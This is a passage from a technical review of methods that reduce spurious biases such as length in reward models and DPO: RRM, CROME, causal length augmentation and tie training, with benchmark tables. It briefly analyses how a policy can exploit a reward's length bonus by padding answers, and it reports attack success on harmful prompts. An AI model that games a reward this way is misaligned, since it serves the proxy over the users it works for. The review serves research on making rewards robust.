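| Chosen and rejected global-warming answers | 1 | The chosen answer wins, as before | Keeps the original preference |
| Chosen global-warming answer and a borrowed answer | 4 | The global-warming answer wins | More dependence on relevance, less on length and format |
| Rejected global-warming answer and a borrowed answer | 4 | The global-warming answer wins | The same |
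| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie | Less dependence on length and format |

Across the whole dataset, a borrowed answer is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the relevant one, so length doesn't predict which answer in a new pair is relevant.

The rules rank even a rejected answer above an answer to a different prompt. Liu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because a language model usually wrote the rejected answer for the prompt at hand. Harmful requests are an exception. If the rejected answer gives dangerous instructions and the borrowed answer is a refusal, the rules label the dangerous answer as the winner.

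The researchers started with 700,000 comparisons. Most of the extra pairs would have been too easy to teach the model much, so the researchers ran a standard reward model on a random half of the extra pairs. They kept a pair only if this standard model's predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, with ties labeled 0.5. This left 2.4 million comparisons, including the originals.

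Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that surface features matter less in mathematics and code. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which proposes a different remedy, also reports that comparing answers with random answers to other prompts is effective.

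In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen training answers. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, added the phrase to some of them at random, and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained with RRM picked answers containing the phrase less often than the standard model did. Because they added the phrase at random, better content can't explain the difference.

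### Length can still count among relevant answers

Liu and colleagues claim to prove that their extra pairs remove the causal arrow from surface features to the label. But the original comparisons are still in the data, and the longer answer wins about 60% of them.

Suppose a reward gives 10 points to any relevant answer, adds 0.4 if that answer is long, and gives 0 to every irrelevant answer, including borrowed ones. Relevant answers beat borrowed ones by at least 10 points, and two borrowed answers tie, so this reward fits all the new labels. It also predicts that a long relevant answer will beat a short one 60% of the time, as in the original data. Training on the new pairs therefore doesn't discourage the length bonus, and a policy can earn it by padding relevant answers.

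The filter may explain why RRM reduced length bias anyway. A reward model that overrates length makes most of its mistakes on pairs where the irrelevant answer is longer, and the filter keeps those pairs. In the final training data, chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones. The model may therefore have learned to penalize length, which offset its original bias, rather than to ignore it.

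### Changing one quality at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose CROME, a method that adds comparisons between relevant answers. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash name five qualities that matter for each prompt, then rewrite the chosen answer to make one quality worse, or the rejected answer to make one better. They instructed it to leave everything else unchanged. They call the resulting pairs causal augmentations.

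The global-warming prompt comes from the paper, and Gemini's rewrites give ten pairs. The original answer beats each version in the middle column and loses to each one in the right-hand column.

| Quality the reward should depend on more | Chosen answer made worse | Rejected answer made better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claims that the gases "make the sky brighter" | Explains the greenhouse effect and how darker surfaces absorb heat |
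| Completeness | Leaves the descriptions in the table blank | Adds that the gases trap heat and that other causes exist |
| Clarity | Removes the explanations of how each cause leads to warming | Explains that "albedo" means reflectivity |
| Format | Turns the table into running text | Adds an introduction and drops the reference to Table 1 |
| Conciseness | Adds chatter and repetition | Drops the table's header and the reference to Table 1 |

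A language model then checked whether each rewrite had changed only the intended quality. It approved all ten except the more concise version of the rejected answer.

CROME also uses neutral augmentations, which put two answers to the same question under an unrelated question and label them a tie. In one example, two answers about the themes of a play appear under a question about serial cables. The loss for these pairs is lowest when the two rewards are equal, while all other pairs use the usual loss. The aim is to make the reward model ignore features that changed by accident during rewriting.

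The researchers started with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Adding the new pairs brought the set to 21 times its original size, and checking and filtering cut it to 3.5 times the original size. The filter used the same threshold as RRM, 0.2.

CROME doesn't need a list of spurious features, but its list of qualities can include format and conciseness, which are often treated as spurious. Format should count here because the user asked for a table. Conciseness is less straightforward, because training the reward model to prefer the original to a padded version teaches it to penalise padding, whereas counterfactual invariance requires both versions to get the same score. A designer may want to discourage padding, but that is a different goal from invariance.

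### Higher benchmark scores, with some exceptions

Srivastava and colleagues trained some reward models that score each answer separately and others that read two answers together and pick one. The table shows the accuracy of the second kind, built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Held-out comparisons | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
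| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| RewardBench pairs whose correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

CROME was slightly worse on data like its training data and better elsewhere, as we would expect if it relied less on features specific to UltraFeedback. When the models scored each answer separately, CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench was smaller (85.5% to 83.5%). The lead also shrank to about 1.8 points when the researchers trained on 20,000 comparisons from a stronger dataset.

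reWordBench alters prompts and answers in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, such as adding typos or jailbreak text. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description because the data weren't available. CROME beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, but was 31 points worse when the losing program was appended to the winning one and vice versa.

Some of CROME's improvement on pairs with shorter correct answers probably comes from recognising when to refuse rather than from reduced length bias. Refusals are short, and CROME was also 12.4 points more accurate than RRM on safety questions. A reward model that preferred short answers would also do well on this test, since the test contains no pairs in which the longer answer is correct.

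On RewardBench 2, CROME scored 1.6 points higher than RRM overall. It was much better on factual questions but worse on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

CROME's ties also seem to contribute less to robustness than its name for them suggests. Without ties, it beat RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench and 9.2 on reWordBench. Adding ties under unrelated questions increased its lead on RewardBench to 5.4 points but reduced its lead on reWordBench to 8.1. Srivastava and colleagues also tried rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style, then labelling the two a tie under the original question. With these ties, CROME led by 3.4 points on RewardBench and 12.5 on reWordBench. Ties between relevant answers therefore improved robustness more, which fits the argument that irrelevant pairs can leave a bias among relevant answers unchanged.

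### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, address only length bias. They sorted answers into five length bins and sampled 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was longer and in a different bin. They then had GPT-4o-mini write several variants of each answer, some with the same content but a different length and others with the same length but different content.

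The global-warming comparison shows how this would work. Call the long chosen answer A and the short rejected answer B. The method can produce these pairs:

| Pair | Label | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| A shortened to B's length, and B | B wins, if the reference model now prefers it | Less dependence on length |
| A, and B padded to A's length | The padded B wins, if the reference model now prefers it | Less dependence on length |
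| A, and a version of A with worse content at the same length | A wins | More dependence on content |
| B, and a version of B with worse content at the same length | B wins | More dependence on content |

Kim and colleagues replaced the original preference labels with scores from an existing reward model, the reference model. If it scored A higher at first but switched to B in more than half of the comparisons with matched lengths, they concluded that A's length had caused its higher original score. By this rule, 47% of the sampled comparisons were biased. They trained only on the switched pairs and the accompanying pairs that vary content, 412,286 in total.

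The rule can misclassify the effect of lost content as length bias. To match B's length, GPT-4o-mini would have to fit A's explanations, example and caveat into about 64 words. If it left some out, the reference model might switch to B because of the missing content. Training could then teach the reward model that a padded version of the answer people rejected is better than the one they chose. Matching the lengths also doesn't stop the reference model from relying on other spurious features.

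Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the variants preserved or changed the meaning as intended. The classifier rejected only about 1% of the variants meant to change the content and even fewer of those meant to preserve it. This may be because GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or because the classifier was lenient.

In human comparisons where people preferred a much shorter answer, the standard reward model agreed with them 24.9% of the time, and a version retrained on the new pairs agreed 49.3% of the time. Retraining removed a strong preference for length but only brought accuracy to about chance. On RewardBench, accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, and the retrained model scored between 49% and 53% in all four categories. These held-out comparisons provide no evidence that the reward model learned to judge content.

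### Best-of-N selection and policy training

All three teams also used their reward models to train policies, keeping the reward models fixed throughout. Liu and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from Gemma-2-9B, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. Srivastava and colleagues did something similar with four answers per prompt and repeated it for three rounds, sampling new answers each time. Kim and colleagues used PPO with a 3-billion-parameter model.

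| Experiment | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Standard | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Standard | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| | RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| | CROME | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |
| Kim and colleagues | Standard | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
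| | Retrained on rewritten pairs | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |

These AlpacaEval results are comparable only within an experiment, partly because Kim and colleagues used a different opponent.

Compared with the standard reward model, RRM made answers 29% shorter in the original experiment but 6% longer in the later one. The two experiments used different training data and a different number of rounds, so it isn't clear why the results differed. CROME's policy wrote answers only 4% shorter than the standard policy's, despite CROME's strong results on pairs with short correct answers.

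Liu and colleagues also trained a version of RRM without ties. Its length-controlled win rate was 51.7%, less than a point below that of the full version, and it scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from pairs where a relevant answer beats a borrowed one.

The third experiment's policy results are better than expected from its reward model's accuracy. Shorter answers alone can't explain the results, because a policy trained with ODIN, the two-headed reward model, wrote answers of similar length and had an ordinary win rate of only 11.3%. Perhaps the retrained reward model ranked the policy's own answers more accurately than those in the benchmarks, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

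The new methods also did better in best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With 64 answers, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.5% to 62.8%. With 32, GPT-4 preferred CROME's selection 45.5% of the time and RRM's 22.0%. GPT-4 had instructions to disregard style and length unless they affected how clear or useful the content was.

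On harmful prompts, choosing from more answers made the results worse with every reward model. As the number of answers (N) rose from 2 to 32, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME.

### Relying on the model that writes the variants

RRM reuses existing text, but the other two methods depend on a language model's judgement and writing, so the model's mistakes can become training data. In one example, Gemini was supposed to make the chosen global-warming answer less concise and change nothing else. The original explains that cleared land reflects less sunlight, which leads to warming. Gemini's version keeps this claim but contradicts it by adding that removing trees causes warming because sunlight "is reflected back", and the checking model passed the rewrite.

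Gemini also didn't keep the qualities separate. In its descriptions, explaining how the causes lead to warming counts toward accuracy, completeness and clarity, so improving one tends to improve the others. It counted a reminder that global warming has many causes as an improvement in both completeness and clarity. If Gemini rates such caveats higher than readers do, CROME will train the reward model to overrate them too.

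Srivastava and colleagues tested this dependence in several ways, using held-out comparisons but no policy training. In one test, they replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model. CROME still beat RRM, but its lead fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.4 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so at least half of the advantage depended on using the stronger model.

They also compared the qualities that the two models listed for 50 prompts. Two other language models judged that, on average, between 3.5 and 3.7 of the five qualities overlapped. The overlap makes it less likely that the lists are arbitrary, but both models could favor qualities that people don't.

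The researchers tested whether CROME merely trains a smaller model to copy the preferences of the language model that writes its rewrites. They had both writers, Gemini and Gemma, judge RewardBench themselves. Gemini scored 85.0%, against 87.9% for the reward model trained on its rewrites, and Gemma scored 83.0%, against 85.2%. CROME therefore does more than imitate these direct judgements. However, the writers judged the answers without first listing the relevant qualities, so the reward models may still have learned preferences that the writers express only when prompted to consider each quality.

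Another experiment replaced the tailored qualities with the same five for every prompt: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench fell considerably. This supports choosing relevant qualities, but the experiment changed both the qualities and whether they were tailored to the prompt, so it doesn't show how much each mattered.

Giving RRM 50% more data left its accuracy almost unchanged, so more data doesn't explain CROME's lead. Writing the variants cost about $120, compared with $300 for training the reward model.

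Rewriting can also introduce surface features of its own, as the tests of RATE showed. CROME has some protection against this, because a rewritten answer is labelled better when Gemini improves it and worse when Gemini degrades it. A general preference for Gemini's style would help with half the pairs and hurt with the other half, as long as the filter keeps similar numbers of each. This doesn't protect against features that appear in only one kind of rewrite, such as extra length in improved answers. Srivastava and colleagues found that length differences in the rewritten pairs were mostly close to zero, and smaller than in the original data. They also used a language model to measure sycophancy, and found that improving rejected answers hardly changed it.

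The evidence on refusals is weaker. Among answers to harmful prompts, 21.3% of the improved versions were refusals, compared with 17.2% of the originally chosen answers. The standard deviations were 13.3 and 9.5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise.

Kim and colleagues show that training on their pairs reduces length bias in two different starting models, but GPT-4o-mini wrote every variant in their main experiments. Repeating the work with variants from another model would show how much the results depend on GPT-4o-mini. People could also compare a sample of the shortened answers with the originals to see how often the apparent length bias was due to lost content.

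## Training on pairs of equally good answers

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a spurious feature gains weight, then proposes tie training. Each training pair consists of two equally good answers to the prompt that differ in a spurious feature such as length, and a coin flip decides which one to record as the winner. The ties in RRM and CROME, by contrast, usually pair two answers to a different question from the one in the prompt.

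### Training a policy without a reward model

Their analysis concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on stored comparisons without a separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score, the Bradley-Terry loss uses the policy's implicit reward, β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). This is the reward for which the policy would be optimal, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels:

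Loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Minimising this loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference policy. If chosen responses tend to be longer, the policy can learn to favour longer responses, just as a reward model can.

Moya and colleagues study log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, plus a constant for each prompt. The gap in implicit reward between two responses is then β θ·Δ, where Δ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and θ is the trained weights minus the reference policy's weights. DPO becomes a logistic regression on feature differences. With β = 1 and reference weights of zero, this is the same as fitting a linear reward model, so the results apply to reward models too. The results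 don't account for language models changing the features themselves during training.

### Two sources of weight on length

When the reward gaps are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, and the best weights solve:

Σθ = (2/β)μ

μ is the average of Δ, and Σ contains the average products of its entries. Suppose that quality and length are the only features, that β is 1, that differences in each feature have a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.6. The equation becomes:

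θ_quality + 0.6 θ_length = 2μ_quality

0.6 θ_quality + θ_length = 2μ_length

If chosen answers exceed rejected ones by 0.25 on average in both quality and length, then μ = (0.25, 0.25). Both weights are then 0.3125, so the policy gives length as much weight as quality.

Moya and colleagues split the weight on length into mean bias and correlation leakage. Mean bias, which contributes 0.78 in this example, arises because chosen answers are longer on average. Correlation leakage, which contributes −0.47, arises because length correlates with quality. It is negative here because the correlation accounts for some of the chosen answers' extra length. If chosen answers were better but not longer on average, only the leakage would remain, and the policy would learn to write shorter answers.

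The paper proves that if either the mean difference or the correlation is nonzero, the weight on length is nonzero, except when their contributions cancel exactly. More comparisons from the same source don't remove this weight, because they only give more precise estimates of the same μ and Σ.

### When the two sources cancel

The exception turns out to be important. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and care only about quality, with true weights w = (0.5, 0). Put the two answers in each pair in random order, and let D be the difference between their features. The first answer wins with probability σ(w·D), so the average difference between winners and losers is:

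μ = E[ D (2σ(w·D) − 1) ] ≈ ½ E[ D (D·w) ] = ½Σw

In the example, this gives μ = (0.25, 0.15). Chosen answers are longer by 0.15 on average, but only because better answers tend to be longer. Solving the two equations gives weights of (0.5, 0). The weight on length is zero because mean bias contributes 0.47 and leakage contributes −0.47.

Assuming small reward gaps only simplifies the algebra. If the policy can represent the raters' rule, and quality and length don't always change together, then with unlimited data the exact DPO loss is lowest at the raters' own weights, however large the gaps are.

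Moya and colleagues acknowledge that exact cancellation can occur, but they set it aside because almost all combinations of μ and Σ rule it out. This reason is inadequate because μ and Σ are related. The raters' choices determine μ, and raters who follow the standard model and care only about quality will produce the cancellation every time. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, summarise the results as showing that these methods make AI systems "care about every feature of actions that correlates with true value", but correlation alone isn't enough for that.

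The appendix on the linear simulations describes several ways of generating data, and most of them break the cancellation:

| How the simulated data arose | Do the two sources cancel? |
|---|---|
| The researchers set the average feature differences directly | Not in general |
| Choices depend on both quality and spurious features, which are uncorrelated | No, because the simulated raters like the spurious features |
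| Choices depend only on quality, which is correlated with the spurious features | Yes |

In the third simulation, the weight on the spurious features rose early in training and then drifted down. After 15,000 steps it was still above the formula's prediction, which Moya and colleagues attribute to reward gaps too large for the straight-line approximation. We would also expect this rise and fall if the weight was heading toward zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to μ, so with μ = (0.25, 0.15), length initially gains weight 60% as fast as quality. Length loses that weight later in training, as the policy comes to fit the choices using quality alone.

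The results of a further simulation are harder to explain. Its listed settings make the labels depend only on quality features, so a linear model should learn to ignore the spurious features. Yet when the researchers reversed the spurious features, accuracy levelled off just below chance, even with up to 50,000 comparisons. The spurious features were probably linked to the labels in some way that the appendix doesn't describe.

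In real preference data, at least four things could break the cancellation:

- Raters may like length itself. A rater who gives quality and length a weight of 0.3125 each would produce the averages of (0.25, 0.25) in the first example. DPO would then have learned the rater's rule correctly, even if the designer wants length ignored.
- The model may measure quality imperfectly. If it can't check a proof, and longer proofs are more often right, length helps to predict the rater's choice even after the model has used everything else it can detect.
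- Training may stop early, while the weight on length is still high.
- Quality and length may always change together, which violates positivity. The data then can't determine how to divide the weight between them. One of the paper's reward-learning simulations is like this, with a quality feature and a spurious feature that never vary separately.

More data of the same kind won't help with the first two problems or the last. Longer training may solve the third.

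### What ties change

Suppose a policy's implicit reward is 1 point higher for the longer of two equally good answers, and a coin flip decides which answer is labelled as preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the longer answer gets the label and 1.31 if the shorter one does, averaging 0.81. Equal rewards would give a loss of 0.69 either way. Training on many such pairs therefore pushes the reward gap towards zero, with no change to the loss function.

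When two equally good answers differ only because one was edited to change its length, counterfactual invariance to length requires them to have equal rewards. Two answers by different people can also be equally good, but invariance alone doesn't require equal rewards for them.

In the linear analysis, ties add nothing to the average difference μ, because each answer is equally likely to win. They add to Σ, but only to the entry for length. If half of the training pairs are ties and their length differences have a variance of 1, the equations for the example with μ = (0.25, 0.25) become:

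0.5 θ_quality + 0.3 θ_length = 0.25

0.3 θ_quality + θ_length = 0.25

The weights change from (0.3125, 0.3125) to about (0.43, 0.12). The weight on quality rises because less of the reward for good answers now comes from length. The weight on length stays above zero because length still correlates with preference in the ordinary comparisons.

Ties that differ more in length have a stronger effect. With several spurious features, under some simplifying assumptions, the spurious weights shrink to at most this fraction of their former size:

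αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

Here α is the share of ordinary comparisons, λ is the variance of the spurious differences in those comparisons, and σ² is their variance in the ties. If 30% of pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ, the fraction is 0.32. The proof also assumes that adding ties doesn't strengthen the combined effect of mean bias and leakage. Linear simulations closely matched the formula.

### Ties that are not quite equal

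The example assumes that the two answers in a tie have exactly the same quality. If they instead differ in quality as much as in length, and the two differences are unrelated, the weights are about (0.19, 0.19). The policy still gives length as much weight as quality, and the ties have only reduced both weights. Moya and colleagues show that ties work well when the quality differences are much smaller than the spurious ones.

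This may help to explain a less encouraging result on natural data. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that including tied pairs in ordinary DPO training made models worse at translation and summarisation. The harm disappeared when they replaced the Bradley-Terry model with versions that treat a tie as a third possible outcome. They also found that including ties kept the policy closer to the reference policy, as we would expect if ties weaken preferences in general.

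It also matters who decides that two answers are equally good. Thornley and colleagues suggest that companies train on pairs that human or AI annotators mark as about equal, instead of discarding them. But annotators who value length as much as quality will mark a tie when one answer's extra length makes up for its lower quality. In the example, adding such ties leaves the weights unchanged at (0.3125, 0.3125), because the ties are consistent with the annotators' existing taste. Ties can reduce a bias that annotators share only if they come from a more careful judgement or from edits known to preserve quality.

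### A neural network and a choice of hotels

Moya and colleagues next tested a small neural network that didn't receive the quality and spurious features separately. They generated both kinds of feature from a hidden quality score, then mixed them by passing them through a fixed random network. The choices depended on the hidden score, and the quality features were noisy measures of it. The listed settings suggest that one spurious feature tracked the score much more precisely than the quality features did, so using it was the best way to predict the choices.

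When the spurious correlations were reversed, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time. Increasing the training data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made no real difference. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy on this reversed data rose to about 70%, although the benefit was small until the dataset was fairly large. Accuracy on data like the training data stayed about the same.

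For the language-model test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including the street number, the building's age and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but correlated with it at 0.99 in training. To make ties, the researchers took two hotels of nearly equal quality and gave one, chosen at random, the most attractive values of all seven details and the other the least attractive. For comparison, they made a second set of ties in which the seven details followed the small remaining difference in quality, so the two hotels looked more alike. Ties made up 30% of the training data in both cases.

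| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the contrast accounts for the 9.8-point difference between them under reversed correlations. In a separate experiment, accuracy under reversed correlations rose by 11.4 points when ties made up just 10% of the training pairs.

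A model that ignored the seven details should do about equally well in all three tests. The high-contrast model was almost 10 points less accurate when the correlation was removed than when it was the same as in training, so the model probably still used those details.

The linear theory doesn't explain why Llama relied on these details so heavily. The most likely reasons are early stopping and a near-failure of positivity. The better hotel always won in the training data, so a model that calculated quality from the price, distance, rating and amenities would not have needed the lobby. But the researchers trained Llama for only one pass through 5,000 comparisons, in which the lobby and the other details almost always pointed to the same hotel as quality did.

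### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are much more useful for training a reward model than others. If the model already gives both answers the same reward, training on the pair changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model on the ordinary comparisons and use it to score a pool of possible ties. They then train a new model on those comparisons and the best ties.

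Their first scoring rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. They measure this reliance by averaging the square of the spurious features' contribution to the reward gap. For a log-linear policy, adding one tie with a small weight reduces reliance in proportion to:

(β / 2N) · tanh(m/2) · a

N is the number of ordinary comparisons, and m is the reward gap that the model currently gives the two tied answers. The tanh term is how strongly the tie pushes on the weights. The last term, a, measures whether that push reduces reliance once the other weights have readjusted. The tie makes the problem worse when a and m have opposite signs. In a linear simulation, the formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties, including every tie it predicted would do harm.

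Calculating a for a language model takes a lot of compute, so the second rule picks the ties with the largest reward gaps, positive or negative. If the spurious differences in the ties are normally distributed and have the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a gap of 2 then has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a gap of 0.2. The ranking is exact only for small additions, because similar ties partly duplicate each other's effect.

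The researchers tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a new version of the hotel task and a task based on real responses to potentially harmful requests. In the second task, the safe response always won, and they inserted blue diamond emojis into both responses, usually more into the safe one. They made ties by replacing the spurious details in the winning hotel's description or by deleting the emojis from the safe response. The table shows accuracy with 500 ties from a pool of 2,000 and with the whole pool.

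| Test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Without ties in training, accuracy on the hotel task was 73.4% with the correlation removed and 30.5% with it reversed. The selection rule that needs more computation did about as well as the simpler one on hotels and worse on emojis. Using all the ties didn't reduce accuracy on hotels like those in training, but it reduced accuracy on emoji data like that in training from 96.1% to 92.6%. In a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, 500 selected ties again did much better than 500 random ones on hotels with the correlation reversed (62.6% using the simpler rule, against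 27.2% for random ties).

The researchers also tested invariance directly by measuring how much the implicit reward changed when they altered only the spurious details. The mean squared change on the hotel task was 27.4 without ties, 5.1 with 500 random ties, 1.4 with 500 selected ties and 0.5 with the whole pool. The typical change, taken as the square root of these values, fell from about 5.2 points without ties to 0.7 with the whole pool. A gap of 0.7 still corresponds to a 67% chance of preferring one of two equally good hotels, so the reward is much closer to invariant but not fully invariant.

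Training an existing model further on ties worked less well. For the model trained on ordinary comparisons, further training on the whole pool raised accuracy on reversed hotels from 30.5% to 80.2%, but it also raised the mean squared change from 27.4 to 32.8. The extra training may have enlarged all the reward gaps, with those due to quality growing faster. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the increased sensitivity to the spurious details.

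All these ties came from edits that were certain to preserve quality. With natural responses, choosing the pairs with the largest reward gaps could select pairs that aren't ties. Suppose a language model shortens 1,000 answers and removes something important from 50 of them. A good reward model will give those 50 pairs large gaps because the shortened answers are worse. The selection rule would then tend to select them, and training on them as ties would teach the reward model that the missing content doesn't matter.

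## Preference data in which users choose their own prompts

The methods described so far address features of the response, such as its length or a planted phrase, but not confounders in the strict sense. When users write their own prompts, for example, their expertise or aims can influence both the prompt and which response they prefer.

There is some evidence that people from different demographic groups ask about different topics. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries write prompts and rate the answers of 21 language models. They sorted most of the opening prompts into 22 topics, then tested whether the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic. Some of these traits did, although every topic drew a diverse set of writers. It is harder to tell from this data whether the same traits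 also affect ratings, because participants rated only the answers to their own prompts.

### When choice rates reveal preferences

Let a person's potential verdict, L(x; y, y′), be 1 if the person would prefer y to y′ and 0 otherwise, and let L on its own be the recorded verdict. The first proposition in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar links the two:

P(L(x; y, y′) = 1) = P(L = 1 | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′)

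The left side is the share of people who would prefer y if everyone judged this pair. The right side is the share who preferred y among those who did judge it, which is all a reward model can learn from.

The proof uses each of the three conditions once. Unconfoundedness means that the people who judged the pair would give the same verdicts, on average, as everyone else, so we can restrict the left side to them. Positivity guarantees that such people exist. Consistency lets us replace their potential verdict on the pair with the one they recorded. Consistency fails if a verdict also depends on what the rater read just before, or on whether the question was the rater's own.

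If the data include the user's type or aim, C, unconfoundedness and positivity need to hold only within each group, and the average verdict is:

P(L(x; y, y′) = 1) = Σ_c P(L = 1 | x, y, y′, C = c) · P(C = c)

This is called backdoor adjustment. It weights each group by its share of all users, not its share of the people who asked this question. Suppose experts make up 20% of users but write 90% of the questions on a niche topic, and that 80% of experts and 30% of laypeople prefer the technical answer. Users then choose the technical answer in 75% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3). The adjusted figure is 40% (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), so most users would prefer the other answer.

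### Positivity for texts nobody has written

Positivity is nearly impossible to achieve in practice with raw text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words. A language model gives each string some tiny chance of occurring, but almost none will ever appear in a dataset, and a trained policy will write responses that no rater has seen.

This is why Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require positivity only for combinations of features. They assume that verdicts depend on the texts only through a few hidden, or latent, features. If only truthfulness and instruction-following matter, and each has three levels, a response has nine possible profiles and a pair has 81. Their second proposition is that, under latent positivity and the other assumptions, the observed choices also determine preferences between texts that nobody has judged.

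This makes the problem manageable, but it requires assuming the right features. If verdicts also depend on tone and the assumed features omit it, the guarantee no longer holds. The proposition also concerns only what the data can determine, so a reward model trained on the data may still learn the wrong features.

Data collection can easily rule out some combinations. Kirk and colleagues told their models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not distort the ratings. The limit was sensible for their purpose, but we can't tell from the ratings how people would judge a 400-word answer.

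Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of combinations that are merely rare. They used UltraFeedback, which scores truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and labelled each pair according to 0.25 × truthfulness + 0.75 × instruction-following. Because the labelling rule was fixed, there was no confounding by users. They trained reward models on subsets in which the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0 to 0.9.

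As the correlation rose, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar test pairs. It fell from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs with the correlation reversed, where one response was more truthful and the other followed the instruction better. The reversed pairs are harder to begin with because their responses are closer under the labelling rule. A response that is one point better on both scores leads by 1, while one that is a point better on instruction-following and a point worse on truthfulness leads by 0.5. This may explain why accuracy started lower on the reversed pairs, but it doesn't explain why it fell further.

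The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so a milder version of this problem exists without any selection. Even at 0.9, every combination was still possible, so the data contained some information, but less than with uncorrelated features. In linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two features makes the variance of their estimated weights 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times as large as with uncorrelated features, so the same precision would require about five times as many comparisons. At a correlation of 1, no amount of data could separate the two weights.

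### One aim for each kind of prompt

HH-RLHF comes close to that extreme. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people created the dataset in two modes. In helpfulness mode, they asked for things like a poem about friendship and favoured the more helpful response. In harmlessness mode, they tried to provoke bad behaviour with requests such as how to hack a phone, and favoured the safer response. The mode therefore influenced both the prompt and which response they preferred.

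To study this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar needed judgments that the dataset doesn't contain, such as which response to a hacking request is more helpful. They used synthetic labels from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), a study of preference data in which the reward model doesn't have access to everything that influenced the rater. They varied ρ, which sets how strongly aim and prompt type are linked in the training data. At ρ = 1, each aim occurs only with its own type of prompt.

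They compared three reward models that all received the user's aim. The first took it as an extra input. The second had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each aim. The third added an adversary that predicted the aim from the shared representation, and used gradient reversal to train the representation to make this prediction difficult. The table shows accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a hacking request judged for helpfulness.

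| ρ in training | Aim as an input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no overlap) | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

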